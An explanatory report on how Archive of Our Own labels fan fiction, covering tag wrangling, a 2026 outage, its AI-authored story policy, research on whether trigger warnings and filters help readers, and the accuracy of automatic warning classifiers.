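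Training begins with about two weeks of online tutorials and discussion with mentors, and AO3 asks volunteers to set aside at least five hours a week for it. Supervisors check their progress, and most new wranglers can handle several fandoms comfortably within three and a half months. After that they choose their own hours, as long as they go through their bins at least once every two weeks. Some spend an hour or two a week, while others report spending ten or more on busy fandoms.

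Wranglers also choose their own fandoms, first come, first served. This probably helps with recruitment, and a volunteer who loves a show will know what its fans' slang means. But it leaves some fandoms without a wrangler, and these are kept on a list. In the same set of questions, one user described helping people whose fandom tags had gone without canonical status for months. The committee advised contacting Support once a tag had been on a visible story for more than a month, preferably with links to help a volunteer identify the source.

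Tags in languages other than English are harder to sort. The guidelines cover only AO3's English-language interface, and wranglers send these tags to a translation team before sorting them. One volunteer said the archive had reached a million works in Chinese.

Even simple changes can take a long time. If a television series reveals a character's surname, wranglers may decide to rename the character's tag, which means creating a new canonical tag, moving every synonym to it and then making the old tag a synonym too. One wrangler says a big renaming can take months. The same volunteer finds the repetition soothing but was less happy with the committee's internal affairs, and blamed slow reform on "organisational inertia or simple lack of manpower." Volunteers also leave, and one OTW newsletter lists a wrangling supervisor and six other wranglers among the departures.

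### The shutdown of October and November 2026

AO3 hosts both the stories and the filters, so readers lose both when the site goes down. On October 29, 2026, AO3 went offline for what its operators first described as maintenance. By the next day, the Organization for Transformative Works (2026) had said on its status page that the reason was a security incident and predicted that the site would be down for two to four weeks. The site came back on November 15, after 17 days. According to Minkel, the longest earlier outage was probably a 30-hour one in 2023, when attackers flooded the site with traffic.

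The OTW said no stories had been deleted. It had no reason to think anyone had taken the user database but could not rule it out, and it advised people to change their passwords. The database holds usernames, email addresses, internet addresses and scrambled passwords, but not real names. The site went down again on November 19 for about 12 hours of preventive maintenance. On December 4 it was still running without user icons, imports from other sites or most download formats.

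The OTW has not published the cause of the outage. Mel Stanfill, the critic of AO3's warnings cited above, who also volunteers for one of the OTW's journals, told Keaten that the return was "relatively quick" and compared the outage with a recent one at Microsoft, which has far more money and paid staff. The comparison is fair to the volunteers, but having so much in one place is still a risk for an archive that had 11 million registered users by June 2026.

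Within hours, some readers were sharing folders of downloaded stories, and by the second day others had put up copies of the archive, hastily built with AI-written code. Minkel reports that these copies led to thousands of takedown requests, and that some writers said they would delete their stories once AO3 returned. Authors had agreed to publish on a site where they could edit a tag, close the comments or remove the story, but they could do none of this to a copy in a stranger's folder. A reader browsing that folder would also have lost AO3's filters, even if the downloaded files still carried labels.

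### Stories written with AI

AO3 accepts stories written wholly or partly with AI, provided they otherwise count as fan works. It announced this in a statement that Fanlore's *AO3 & AI Generated Content* dates to May 13, 2023. The archive aims to include as much as possible, so it considers fan works that fans make with AI part of what it exists to preserve. An author who posts many of them in a short time may still break its spam rules. AO3 said it was still discussing the policy internally and would announce any change. The statement drew 862 comments on AO3's news page alone.

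More than two years later, AO3 still had no plans for a ban, according to Columbia News Service's *Fanfiction Authors Say AI Comments Undermine Vital Reader–Writer Connections* (2025). One reason was that nobody can prove a story is AI-generated unless its author says so. Detection programs may also wrongly flag translated stories and stories by non-native English speakers, which would be a serious problem on an archive with so many international authors.

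AO3 doesn't require authors to disclose their use of AI. The mandatory tags cover a story's rating, warnings, fandom and language, and none of them concerns how the author wrote it. Authors can disclose AI use in an additional tag, and readers can then exclude stories with that tag.

Fanlore's *AI generated* describes how Pixiv, a Japanese site for art and fiction, requires users to tag AI-generated work and lets others hide it through their settings. SquidgeWorld, a smaller fan fiction archive, bans such work except for excerpts in essays. Pixiv's rule gives readers more assurance than AO3's optional tag, but it has the same problem of proof, because a dishonest author can leave off a required tag just as easily. AO3 authors also have a reason not to disclose AI use, since many readers there dislike AI-written fiction and would filter it out. An exclusion filter for AI therefore mainly hides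 work by authors who disclosed using it.

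## What warnings and filters do for readers

AO3 leaves readers to protect themselves, so its approach works only if labels and filters help them. Defenders of these tools make three claims. The first is that a warning softens distress, because a reader who knows that a torture scene is coming can brace for it. The second is that a warning leads people to avoid the content, and the third is that a filter keeps them from encountering it at all.

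Psychologists have tested the claims about distress and avoidance many times but have hardly studied filters. Most of their experiments concern trigger warnings, which tell people that upcoming material may upset them, especially if it reminds them of a past trauma. Participants typically see a few images, a film clip or a short passage that the researchers picked, whereas readers on AO3 pick their own stories and can stop at any point.

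### Distress before and after

*A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) combined the results of 12 studies, most of which randomly assigned people to receive a warning or not. The effect sizes in the table come from the paper's 2022 preprint, as reported in a summary of the same title on Life in Mind, an Australian suicide-prevention site. The number of studies behind each outcome comes from *Caution*, an article by the Association for Psychological Science (APS).

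| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning (d) | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distress before seeing the material | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Distress after seeing it | 9 | 0.02 | -0.05 to 0.10 |
| Avoiding the material | 5 | 0.06 | -0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding the material | 3 | 0.06 | -0.02 to 0.14 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. An effect of 0.43 is moderate. If scores follow a bell curve, about two thirds of the people who got a warning were more anxious beforehand than the average person who didn't. The interval is wide, so the true effect could be anywhere from slight to large.

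The estimate for distress afterwards is much more precise. It is close to zero, and the interval excludes all but very small effects in either direction. This is good evidence that the warnings in these studies did not reduce distress. The research also included the people warnings are meant for. The researchers wrote in Heterodox Academy's *The Illusion of 'Following the Science' in the War Over Trigger Warnings* that the studies had more than 7,000 participants, and that 142 of the 144 effects they combined came from samples that included trauma survivors.

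The evidence is weaker on long-term effects and on young people. National Elf Service's *Trigger warnings*, an appraisal by three suicide-prevention researchers, reports that most of the studies measured immediate reactions in a single session, and that all the participants were adults, mostly in Western countries. Someone who reads fan fiction every night might see thousands of warnings a year. Bridgland and her coauthors acknowledge that small effects could add up over time.

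It is also uncertain how far the result applies to AO3's labels. The meta-analysis included only studies whose warnings told participants that the content might bring up memories or emotions connected with their past. It excluded general ratings such as PG-13, so it provides no evidence about a rating like "Explicit." A tag such as "Torture" is somewhere in between, because it names what is in the story, as many trigger warnings do, but doesn't tell readers how they are likely to feel. Since readers also use tags to find stories they want, a tag may cause less dread than a formal warning, but these experiments didn't test that.

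One experiment did use a written passage. In *Student reactions to traumatic material in literature*, Kimble, Koide and Flack gave 123 undergraduates a passage involving physical and sexual assault, after a positive, negative or neutral trigger warning. The type of warning made no difference to their distress, which was higher right after reading than 2 or 14 days later. Students who met the criteria for a provisional diagnosis of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) were more distressed at all three times. Every student received a warning, so the experiment can't show what would have happened without one.

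### Whether the wording matters

Defenders of warnings often reply that researchers have tested bad ones. A reader who sees only "TW," for "trigger warning," learns that something unpleasant is coming but not what it is. AO3's tags are usually more specific, so they might work better.

*How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response* (Setionago, 2026) describes a study of 143 healthy adults by Hannah Willems and three colleagues. One group read a detailed warning that described the violence in a film and mentioned possible reactions, such as anxiety or intrusive memories. A second group read only that the content might be distressing, and a third saw only an age restriction. Everyone then watched a 12-minute film with physical and sexual violence and a fatal car accident, and kept a diary of unwanted memories for three days.

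Neither warning reduced anxiety before or after the film. But over the next three days, people who got the vague warning had significantly more intrusive memories than those who got the detailed one, and felt less able to cope with such memories. The researchers suggest that a vague warning signals a threat without identifying it, so people become more alert to anything that might be the threat.

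*How to Design a Trigger Warning* (Willems, Glombiewski and colleagues, 2026), a conference abstract covering two studies, concludes that warnings are "most beneficial" when they name the content and the likely emotional reactions. But in the film experiment, the group that saw only an age restriction also did not have the extra intrusive memories that followed the vague warning, so a detailed warning seems better than a vague one but not clearly better than none. AO3's label "Creator Chose Not To Use Archive Warnings" is vague by design. If the result holds for fiction, a reader who opens a story with that label without checking its other tags could be worse off than if she had seen no label.

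Other evidence suggests that wording matters less. The meta-analysis reports that vague and specific warnings produced similar results, and concludes that rewriting warnings is unlikely to help. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024) examines the blurred screens that social media sites place over upsetting images. Adding a short description of the image did not make people feel worse, but most still uncovered the image, and they were about as distressed as people who got no description. The paper still recommends descriptions because they inform people without adding to their distress.

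Warning screens are more promising when they also tell people how to cope with the content. *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* reports experiments that added such instructions. In the first study, participants were trained beforehand in distraction and in reappraisal, which means thinking about an upsetting thing in a different way. The instructions reduced distress, unlike ordinary warning screens. But a reader who opens a horror story to be frightened is unlikely to want help reducing that fear.

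### Whether people look away

The meta-analysis found no overall effect on avoidance, and the published paper calls the findings "mixed" because warnings sometimes made people more likely to look. The British Psychological Society's *Do trigger warnings work as intended?* reports that in one experiment, people choosing between articles tended to pick the ones with trigger warnings. Researchers call this the "forbidden fruit" effect.

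Avoidance is hard to study in a laboratory because participants may feel they should look at whatever the researchers show them. Victoria Bridgland, who led the meta-analysis, has called taking part in a lab study "inherently coercive." She and two colleagues therefore asked 261 people aged 17 to 25 to keep a daily diary for a week, noting any trigger warnings they saw on social media and whether they looked at the content.

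*Curiosity killed the trigger warning*, Flinders University's press release for the study, reports that nearly 90% of those who saw a warning still chose to view the content. That figure includes people who looked only some of the time. Dolan (2025), in *Trigger warnings spark curiosity more than caution, new research indicates*, reports that about 11% avoided the content every time and more than a third looked every time, so roughly half must have looked at some posts and skipped others. People who skipped a post often said they weren't interested or preferred not to see something specific in it, such as animal cruelty. More than half of those who looked said they were curious.

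People with a history of trauma, or with more symptoms of PTSD, depression or anxiety, were no more likely than others to avoid content that carried a warning. This seriously challenges the claim that warnings help vulnerable people stay away, but the evidence comes from a small group. Fewer than half of the participants saw any warning that week, and those who did saw about four on average. If about 125 people saw one, only 14 or so consistently avoided the content, too few to detect any but a large difference between people with and without trauma.

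The diary study also had no comparison group. On a social media feed, anyone scrolling past an image without a warning will see it, so a blurred screen prevents some encounters even if it leads only one person in ten to skip the image. The university suggests that warnings may lead people to view things they would otherwise have ignored, but a diary of warned posts can't show that.

The average effect of warnings on avoidance may also hide two opposite effects. Marchant, Lewis and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, surveyed 5,294 social media users, mostly young women and girls in their teens, 95% of whom had harmed themselves. Around a third said a warning specifically about self-harm would make them less likely to view a post, while almost 40% said it would make them more likely to. If respondents behave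 as they predicted, the average would change little even though the warning affected most of them.

Labels on fiction are largely meant for this sorting. AO3's "Torture" tag is meant to help some readers avoid a story and others find it, so it could work even if its average effect on avoidance were zero. Self-harm is a harder case because people may seek out content that hurts them, and a specific label would make that content easier to find as well as to avoid. In the survey, about three quarters of those who had harmed themselves said they had done so more severely because of content they saw online.

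The survey provides weaker support for specific warnings than its abstract implies. According to the abstract, 64% of respondents would be "very likely" to click on a post with a generic warning, against 15% for a self-harm warning. But elsewhere the paper describes the answers about self-harm warnings as a scale from much less likely to much more likely to look, so the two percentages probably measure different things, and the gap between them may be weak evidence of which warning is more effective. The respondents were also volunteers predicting their own behavior.

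Some critics think avoidance would be a bad outcome even if warnings led to it. According to the meta-analysis, avoiding reminders of a trauma tends to make PTSD worse, and therapists encourage patients to face those reminders. This is a good reason not to recommend warnings as treatment, but it is a weak argument against labeling fiction. Therapists plan exposure with the patient's agreement, which is very different from coming across an unexpected rape scene in a romance. Nobody needs to read a particular piece of fan fiction, whereas a student who skips a lecture on trauma may miss part of the course.

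### Why people want warnings anyway

*Students' Beliefs About Trigger Warnings* (Sevincer, Tenbrueggen and Sokolis, 2024) reports that 83% of 198 German students said people should get a warning before potentially upsetting material. The researchers suspected that students supported warnings because they overestimated what warnings do. This was partly right, since 48% thought a warning would lead them to avoid the material. But only 31% expected a warning to soften their reaction, and 60% expected it to make them feel worse beforehand, as the experiments had found.

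At least half of the students therefore wanted warnings but did not expect the warnings to protect them emotionally. Some may have been thinking of other people, since 71% believed that warnings lead others to avoid material. Others may have wanted to know what was coming.

The best reply to the experiments comes from defenders of warnings, who argue that warnings let people make an active choice, which can be worth having even if the reader ends up just as upset. Averages of distress don't measure whether a reader knew about a torture scene before she agreed to read it. Bridgland herself does not want to ban warnings and still gives them in her classes, although she tells students that the warnings won't change how they feel.

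A related argument is that warnings show respect. Pratt, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Sending Signals*, tested this with 738 American undergraduates. Each student watched two short videos of instructors lecturing about PTSD. Before each lecture, the instructor gave a trigger warning, called the room a "safe space" where students could disengage if needed, did both, or did neither. The students then rated the instructor and imagined being in the class.

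The trigger warning had almost no effect on how trustworthy the instructor seemed (d = -0.02) or how safe students thought they would feel in the class (d = -0.001). Its effect on how caring the instructor seemed was inconclusive. The safe-space message clearly made the instructor seem more caring (an effect of 0.41) and made students feel safer (an effect of 0.23), but these benefits shrank when the instructor also gave a trigger warning. Students with a history of trauma reacted much like everyone else, although 144 of the 329 said the lecture had reminded them of their trauma.

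Even so, 89% of the same students supported trigger warnings. The experiment didn't measure distress or avoidance, but it weakens the claim that a warning makes people feel cared for, at least when an instructor reads out standard wording. Unlike the warning, the safe-space message gave students explicit permission to stop, which readers on AO3 already have because they can close the page.

The film experiment also gives little support to the argument from respect. Participants reported feeling highly respected and free to choose, including those who saw only an age restriction.

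### Which labeled works people like

Researchers can also study labels by observing what people do with labeled works outside experiments. Kovacs, Kazemian and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems*, assembled two large datasets for this purpose. One covers 306,111 AO3 stories and 46 million "kudos," the archive's version of likes, from identifiable users. The researchers grouped the stories' tags under 36 warnings, using categories that an earlier team had devised. The other dataset combines film ratings with warnings from Does the Dog Die?, a site where users vote on whether a film contains content such as a dead animal or a kidnapping.

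For each warning, the researchers compared the average popularity of works with and without it and tested whether the gap was larger than chance alone would produce. The table shows the results for AO3's ten most common warnings. The average story had 150 kudos from identifiable users.

| Warning on the AO3 story | Difference in average kudos | Distinguishable from chance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pornography | +34.9 | yes |
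| Abuse | +24.0 | yes |
| Other sexual content | +19.5 | yes |
| Sexual abuse | +19.0 | yes |
| Medical content | +12.6 | yes |
| Violence | +1.5 | no |
| Abusive language | -0.3 | no |
| Mental health | -2.7 | no |
| Blood or gore | -22.9 | yes |
| Death | -40.0 | yes |

AO3's readers evidently don't treat every warning as a reason to stay away. Stories about abuse received more kudos than others, and stories about death received far fewer. Films with sexual content had slightly lower ratings, and films with sad endings had slightly higher ones. All the film differences were at most 0.15 on a scale from 0.5 to 5.

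These differences don't show that the labels themselves attracted or repelled anyone. Stories about sex may be longer, belong to bigger fandoms or differ in some other way that earns kudos. Kudos also come only from people who opened the story, and the label influences who does. A story marked "Major Character Death" loses many readers who might have enjoyed most of it, while people who open one marked as pornographic were mostly looking for pornography.

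Kovacs and colleagues also asked whether recommendation algorithms push people toward content that carries warnings. For each of 1,000 users per collection, they compared the share of works with a given warning in the user's history with the share in 100 recommendations. If 10% of the stories a reader had liked contained gore, and 15% of her recommendations contained it, the algorithm had amplified gore by 50%.

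The personalized algorithms, which recommend what similar users liked, amplified content with warnings least in both collections. On average, they recommended less of it than users had already chosen. The most amplification came from recommending the most popular films and, on AO3, random stories. These results go against the common fear that personalization leads people to ever more extreme material. But the study was a simulation in which nobody read the recommended stories, and the personalized algorithm for AO3 was generally worse at predicting what users would like than a list of popular works. An algorithm that a company tuned to keep people reading might behave differently.

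Kudos on AO3 record only what readers liked, which limits how well an algorithm could use them to replace filters. If a reader has never given kudos to a story about suicide, she may hate such stories or may never have come across one, and an algorithm can't distinguish these cases from her kudos. An exclusion filter avoids this problem because the reader states what she doesn't want.

### Labeling outside a committed community

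Writers on AO3 label their work partly because the posting form requires it and partly because they are readers too. The web's first attempt at a general labeling system, the Platform for Internet Content Selection (PICS), had neither advantage. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published PICS in 1996 as a standard format for labels that browsers could read. Website owners could rate their own pages, as could outside groups, and parents could set a browser to block pages that exceeded a chosen level of sex or violence.

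The Internet Content Rating Association (ICRA), founded in 1999, took over the best-known self-rating system and tried to persuade website owners to use it, but most never did. A news site or a shop gained almost nothing by labeling its own nudity and violence, and a pornographic site that labeled itself honestly became easier to block. Parents who blocked unlabeled pages lost most of the web, while those who allowed them had a filter that missed most of what it was meant to block. ICRA's labels were withdrawn in 2010.

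AO3's posting form requires writers to apply some labels but leaves other tags optional. Social media users have no such form. *The use of trigger warnings on social media* (Paradise Vit and Puzis, 2025) examined nearly 5 million posts from X, formerly Twitter, that carried one of 11 hashtags on subjects such as rape, suicide and child abuse. Most of the posts had no trigger warning. A separate set of 48,168 posts with the trigger-warning hashtag showed that users had applied it more often over the years and to a wider range of subjects.

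The figure of 5 million overstates the problem in one respect. The researchers could find the posts only because the people who wrote them had added hashtags such as "#selfharm," though not as warnings, and a user who muted that hashtag could have avoided the posts. Many of the posts may also have been news or campaigns against abuse. But the count leaves out posts that described abuse without a hashtag, and no hashtag filter would catch those.

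Bluesky, a social network that resembles Twitter, makes labeling less dependent on authors. Authors can mark their own posts as adult content, but since March 2024 users have also been able to subscribe to labeling services that other people run. A user who is afraid of spiders could subscribe to a service that labels pictures of them, and choose whether to hide those posts, cover them with a warning or see them as usual.

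This arrangement doesn't need the author's cooperation, but someone has to be willing to do the labeling, just as AO3's tags need wranglers. A service can label a post only after it goes up, so the first people to see it may get no warning. Users also have to trust strangers' judgment about what counts as racism, for example. But they can drop a service whose judgment they dislike, while AO3's readers have no such choice about the committee that enforces its warnings.

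### Personal controls and the missing research on filters

People generally say they want this kind of control. In the survey by Marchant and colleagues, 88% of those who answered the question wanted more control over what they saw on social media. In focus groups held before the survey, people suggested warnings that users could define themselves and easier ways to mute keywords. The survey's respondents had reason to want such tools, since 83% had seen self-harm content they hadn't searched for.

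Half of the same respondents thought that the rules platforms introduced in 2019 had made social media safer, but 79% thought that restrictions could make someone feel bad or isolated. About 90% of those who had lost a post because of its mental health or self-harm content said that the removal had harmed them, often because the platform had objected to healed scars. Most respondents also saw a social drawback to warnings, with 89% thinking that marking a post could draw more attention to the person who posted it.

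People can want control over what they see and also want platforms to restrict what others see. Jhaver and Zhang (2023), in *Do Users Want Platform Moderation or Individual Control?*, surveyed 984 American adults about hate speech, violent content and sexually explicit content. People who strongly supported free speech were more likely to prefer personal settings to platform-wide moderation, while those who thought the content had bad effects on others were less likely to. A personal filter can't satisfy someone who objects to other people reading a story.

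There is very little direct evidence on whether exclusion filters work. None of the experiments described above let people choose in advance which subjects to exclude and then counted how often they met those subjects anyway. A filter will hide correctly labeled stories once the reader has set it, but researchers don't know how many readers set filters, how often unlabeled stories get through, or whether readers with filters are less upset over months of reading.

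The experiments on warnings can't fill this gap, because people respond to a warning when they reach the content but set a filter beforehand. Someone looking at a blurred image has to resist curiosity, the main reason people give for looking. A reader who excludes "Torture" before she searches has no particular story in front of her to be curious about. People may plausibly choose more cautiously then, so a filter might succeed where a warning fails, but researchers would have to test this.

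Such a test would be harder to run than a laboratory study of warnings. A reader notices when an unwanted scene gets past her filter, but she never learns about the stories it hid, so surveying readers would reveal mostly the filter's failures. Researchers would need an archive's cooperation to compare what readers saw with what they would have seen without the filter, and they would need someone to check the unlabeled stories.

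## Automatic labeling of fiction

On AO3, authors label their own stories and volunteers link the tags. Nobody does this for a story an AI assistant writes, so a program has to. Researchers have studied automatic labeling mostly on fan fiction, because AO3 holds millions of stories already labeled by hand.

The program, a classifier, takes a fixed list of warnings and returns all that apply to the story, which may be several or none. PAN's *Trigger Detection 2023* (2023), the web page for a public contest in this task, specifies "all appropriate trigger warnings, but not more."

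Researchers usually compare the classifier's labels with the ones the authors chose. Precision is the share of the classifier's labels that are right. Recall is the share of the labels a collection should have that the classifier actually assigns. Suppose 100 stories in a collection contain torture, and a classifier labels 50 stories "torture," 40 of them correctly. Its precision is 40/50, or 0.8, and its recall is 40/100, or 0.4. A score called F1 combines the two:

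F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In this example F1 is about 0.53, below the ordinary average of 0.6, because the formula gives more weight to the weaker measure. A classifier that labeled every story "torture" would have perfect recall, but its poor precision would keep its F1 low.

### Thirty-six warnings at once

Much of this research comes from Webis, a research group across several German universities. For *Trigger Warning Assignment as a Multi-Label Document Classification Problem*, Wiegmann, Wolska and colleagues (2023) collected nearly every public story posted on AO3 from its launch in 2008 to August 2021, a total of 7.9 million works and 58 billion words.

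The researchers decided what to warn about by merging guidelines from eight universities, including Cambridge, Stanford and Toronto, into a list of 36 warnings. Twenty-nine are specific, such as "kidnapping," and seven are broad categories for related content that fits none of the specific ones. The researchers then matched authors' tags to the list. They sorted the 2,000 most common tags, which made up about half of all tag uses, by hand and relied on the tag wranglers' links for many of the rest. For example, a tag that wranglers had linked to "Abuse" usually got the abuse warning too.

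The best of four classifiers had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.40, for an F1 of about 0.5. It missed six in ten of the warnings indicated by the story writers' tags. These figures pool the results for all 36 warnings, so the common ones count most. The plain average of the 36 F1 scores was only 0.30.

| Warning | Stories with the warning | F1 of the best overall classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
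| Pornography | 616,971 | 0.88 |
| Violence | 155,541 | 0.33 |
| Suicide | 49,364 | 0.32 |
| Childbirth | 43,375 | 0.63 |
| Racism | 4,358 | 0.17 |
| Abortion | 1,984 | 0.32 |
| Body-shaming | 265 | 0.00 |

Rare themes are hard to label because a classifier has few examples to learn from. Rarity isn't the only factor, since scores were much higher for childbirth than for violence, and higher for abortion than for racism. Stories about childbirth and abortion probably use words that seldom appear elsewhere, whereas a racist scene may contain no slurs.

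Long stories caused a different problem because one of the two neural language models in the test could process only the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) and the other only the first 4,096. Half of the stories were longer than about 3,000 words and a tenth were longer than 21,000, so the models often could not process a murder in the last chapter. The best classifier used a cruder method, counting words, but it covered the whole story. Current language models can process an entire novel at once, which largely removes this limit.

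*Overview of PAN 2023* (Bevendorff et al., 2023) describes a contest in which six teams labeled AO3 stories of up to 6,000 words, with 32 possible warnings. The teams divided the stories into chunks. The best pooled F1 was 0.75, but the best average F1 across warnings was only 0.35. Two of the weaker teams gave a story a warning only if most of its chunks seemed to warrant it. That rule suits themes that run through a whole story, but it can miss a single torture scene that justifies a warning on an otherwise harmless novel.

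All these scores measure agreement with authors' own tags, which are sometimes wrong. If an author forgot to tag a suicide, a classifier that correctly labeled it lost points. Qiao and Pope tried to predict ratings instead of warnings in *Content Rating Classification for Fan Fiction* (2022) and found some evidence that authors' own ratings were wrong. The classifiers may therefore be somewhat better than their scores suggest. But Wiegmann and colleagues tested them only on stories with at least one warning, and more than half of the works in the full collection had none. Precision would probably fall if those works were included, because the classifiers would have many more chances to apply a warning wrongly.

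### Violence alone

Classifiers that detect only violence do much better. *Trigger Warnings: Bootstrapping a Violence Detector for Fan Fiction* (Wolska, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2023) reports F1 scores of about 0.8 to 0.9, compared with 0.33 for violence in the larger study. One reason is that the paper used AO3's required warning for graphic violence, which has a single definition. The "violence" label in the larger study covered optional tags for anything from slapping to torture.

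The other reason is that half of the test stories were violent, compared with about 13% on AO3. On a random sample, the best classifier caught 87% of the violent stories with a precision of 0.86, which means it wrongly labeled about 14% of the nonviolent ones. Among 1,000 typical AO3 stories, 130 would be violent, and the same classifier would label about 113 of them correctly. But it would also label about 123 of the 870 nonviolent stories as violent, so more than half of its warnings would be wrong. In an earlier version of the study (2022), the best classifier's precision fell from about 0.77 to 0.62 when the share of violent stories fell from 40% to 20%.

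The words that counted most toward violence included "blood," "dead" and "screams," while "kiss" counted most against it. A classifier like this would probably flag a battle scene, but it could miss a chapter in which an officer calmly tells a prisoner what will happen to his family.

### How far people agree

A warning on a whole story doesn't show which passage prompted it. In *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024) took 4,135 five-sentence passages from AO3 stories and asked three people whether each one needed a particular warning. The eight warnings included violence, death, racism and misogyny. The annotators were asked to answer as someone who had suffered from what the warning covered and wanted to be warned about it.

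At least one annotator wanted a warning on 1,901 of the passages, but all three wanted one on only 353. Agreement averaged 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, ranging from 0.22 for war to 0.52 for racism. Some annotators were more sensitive than others. One wanted a warning on 9% of the violence passages, while the other two each wanted one on 25%. Heavy slurs and very graphic descriptions often got all three votes, while annotators tended to disagree about fantasy settings and background mentions.

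Requiring two votes for a warning instead of one halves the share of passages that need a warning, from 46% to 23%. Neither threshold is right for every reader. An archive has to pick one for everybody, but an AI provider could let each user choose.

The researchers also tested classifiers on sets in which half of the passages needed a warning, so guessing would be right half the time. Most models averaged 60% to 70% accuracy, and the best result was 82%. Models trained on the passages did worse when the test passages came from a different set of keywords. General language models such as GPT-4 and Mixtral, given only instructions and a few examples, mostly stayed about as accurate. They made most of their mistakes on passages where annotators disagreed, and Mixtral was right about only 30% of the passages that a single annotator had voted to label. No annotator wanted a warning on a passage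 about a medical student who has to pay his tuition with a corpse, but every model labeled it as needing one.

If people disagree this much about passages, writers who use the same warning might mean different things by it. *Trigger Warnings Are Grounded in a Shared Vocabulary* (Heineking, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AO3 stories that carried warnings for emotional, physical or sexual abuse, and found that their vocabulary matched a dictionary of terms related to abuse. Heineking's thesis on the same question, *Trigger Warnings in Fanfiction* (2024), counted words that one would expect with each warning, such as "punch" and "bruise" for physical abuse. Between 38% and 55% of these words were significantly more common in stories with the matching warning than in comparable stories.

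Authors who never consulted each other thus use these warnings in broadly similar ways, so their labels are reasonable training data. The result is an average over many stories, though, and can't show whether a particular story is labeled correctly. The 2026 study also cautions that a word may be common in stories with a warning but unrelated to the abuse.

### Language models and written policies

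*TWeddit* (Bandela, Parthasarathy and Garg, 2026) collected 5,000 true personal stories of pregnancy, abortion, miscarriage and sexual violence from Reddit. GPT-4o-mini, a small general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, was given only the warnings' definitions and three labeled examples. It got an average F1 of 0.78 across seven broad warnings on the first stories the researchers labeled.

The Webis classifier scored 0.37 on the Reddit stories, and Bandela and colleagues conclude that it may not work well outside fan fiction. However, a classifier of the same type had scored only 0.43 on fan fiction with seven broad warnings, so the change of genre may explain little of the low score on Reddit. Current models are far stronger than GPT-4o-mini and would very likely beat the 2023 scores on fiction too. It is harder to predict how well they would assign 36 specific warnings to a long novel, because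 personal accounts on a few known subjects are easier to label.

Clearer instructions may also help. In the second half of his thesis, Heineking had a language model play annotators from different backgrounds. These simulated annotators agreed significantly more often when the instructions discouraged personal judgment and listed examples of what counted. They may not behave like real ones, but the result fits AO3's experience that volunteers can enforce a warning more consistently when its definition is narrow.

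Some newer classifiers work directly from written instructions. A conventional classifier has to infer what a label means from thousands of examples, so changing the definition requires retraining. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable language models that take a written policy along with the text to be classified. They return a decision and the reasoning behind it, and a developer can edit the policy without retraining the model.

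OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends that a policy contain instructions, definitions, criteria and a few short borderline examples. A policy for torture might define it as deliberately causing a captive severe pain, and require the label only if the story shows this happening. A reader who wants to avoid even passing references could use a stricter version that labels those too. Readers can't adjust AO3's "Torture" tag in this way because each author decides what it covers.

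OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than its policy-following models. These models are also slow and expensive to run, so OpenAI suggests first using a small, fast classifier to pick out the texts that need a closer look. In its guide, it recommends policies of 400 to 600 tokens and warns that checking several at once slightly reduces accuracy. At 500 tokens each, policies for all 36 Webis warnings would take up 18,000 tokens, well above the roughly 10,000 at which OpenAI says results are still reasonable, so a provider would have to check each story several times with different policies.

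The accuracy of these classifiers can also depend on irrelevant details, such as the order of their rules. *LPG* (2026) reports that reordering the same rules changed the accuracy of DynaGuard, another policy-following classifier, by up to 7.4 percentage points.

Most policy-following classifiers are meant to enforce safety rules, not to help readers choose what to read. *SingGuard* (2026) describes one that starts with more than 80 types of risk and lets its operator narrow, widen or replace the rules at the time of use. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) supplies ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. These classifiers could also label a war novel, but OpenAI's published tests of its gpt-oss-safeguard classifier cover content moderation and chatbot queries, not warnings on long fiction.

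### What a filter leaves behind

A reader doesn't notice a classifier's F1. She notices how often an unwanted story gets past her filter, which depends on three numbers. Let p be the share of all stories that contain the theme, r the classifier's recall, and f the share of stories without the theme that get the label by mistake. If the filter hides every labeled story, the visible stories include a share p(1 − r) of the whole collection that has the theme and a share (1 − p)(1 − f) that doesn't. The share of visible stories with the theme is therefore:

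p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

A realistic value for p, the share of stories that contain the theme, is 5%, because the average warning in Kovacs and colleagues' AO3 data applied to 5.26% of stories. Suppose the filter has a recall of 0.9 and f, the share of other stories it wrongly hides, is 2%. Out of 1,000 stories, it hides 45 of the 50 that contain the theme and 19 of the 950 that don't. The reader is left with 936 stories, five of which contain the theme.

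| Recall | Visible stories with the theme | Roughly one in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 5% | 20 |
| 0.4 | 3.1% | 32 |
| 0.9 | 0.5% | 187 |
| 0.99 | 0.05% | 1,900 |

Someone who reads a story a day without a filter would come across the theme about every three weeks. A filter with a recall of 0.4, the pooled figure from the 2023 study, would reduce that to about once a month, so it would hardly be worth setting. A recall of 0.9 would reduce it to about twice a year.

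False labels have much less effect on what gets through. If f rose from 2% to 20% while recall stayed at 0.9, the share of unwanted stories among those shown would rise only from 0.53% to 0.65%. But out of every 1,000 stories, the filter would hide 190 harmless ones instead of 19. A very cautious reader might accept that in return for higher recall. Wiegmann and colleagues (2023) also favor recall, because they think a missed warning does more harm than an unnecessary one.

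How much violence remains after filtering also depends on which fandoms the reader chooses. Wolska and colleagues found that the share of violent stories ranged from about 5% to 30% across AO3's 100 most common fandoms. In a fandom at the top of that range, a filter with a recall of 0.9 would still leave violence in 4.2% of the visible stories, nearly the same share as in the least violent fandoms with no filter.

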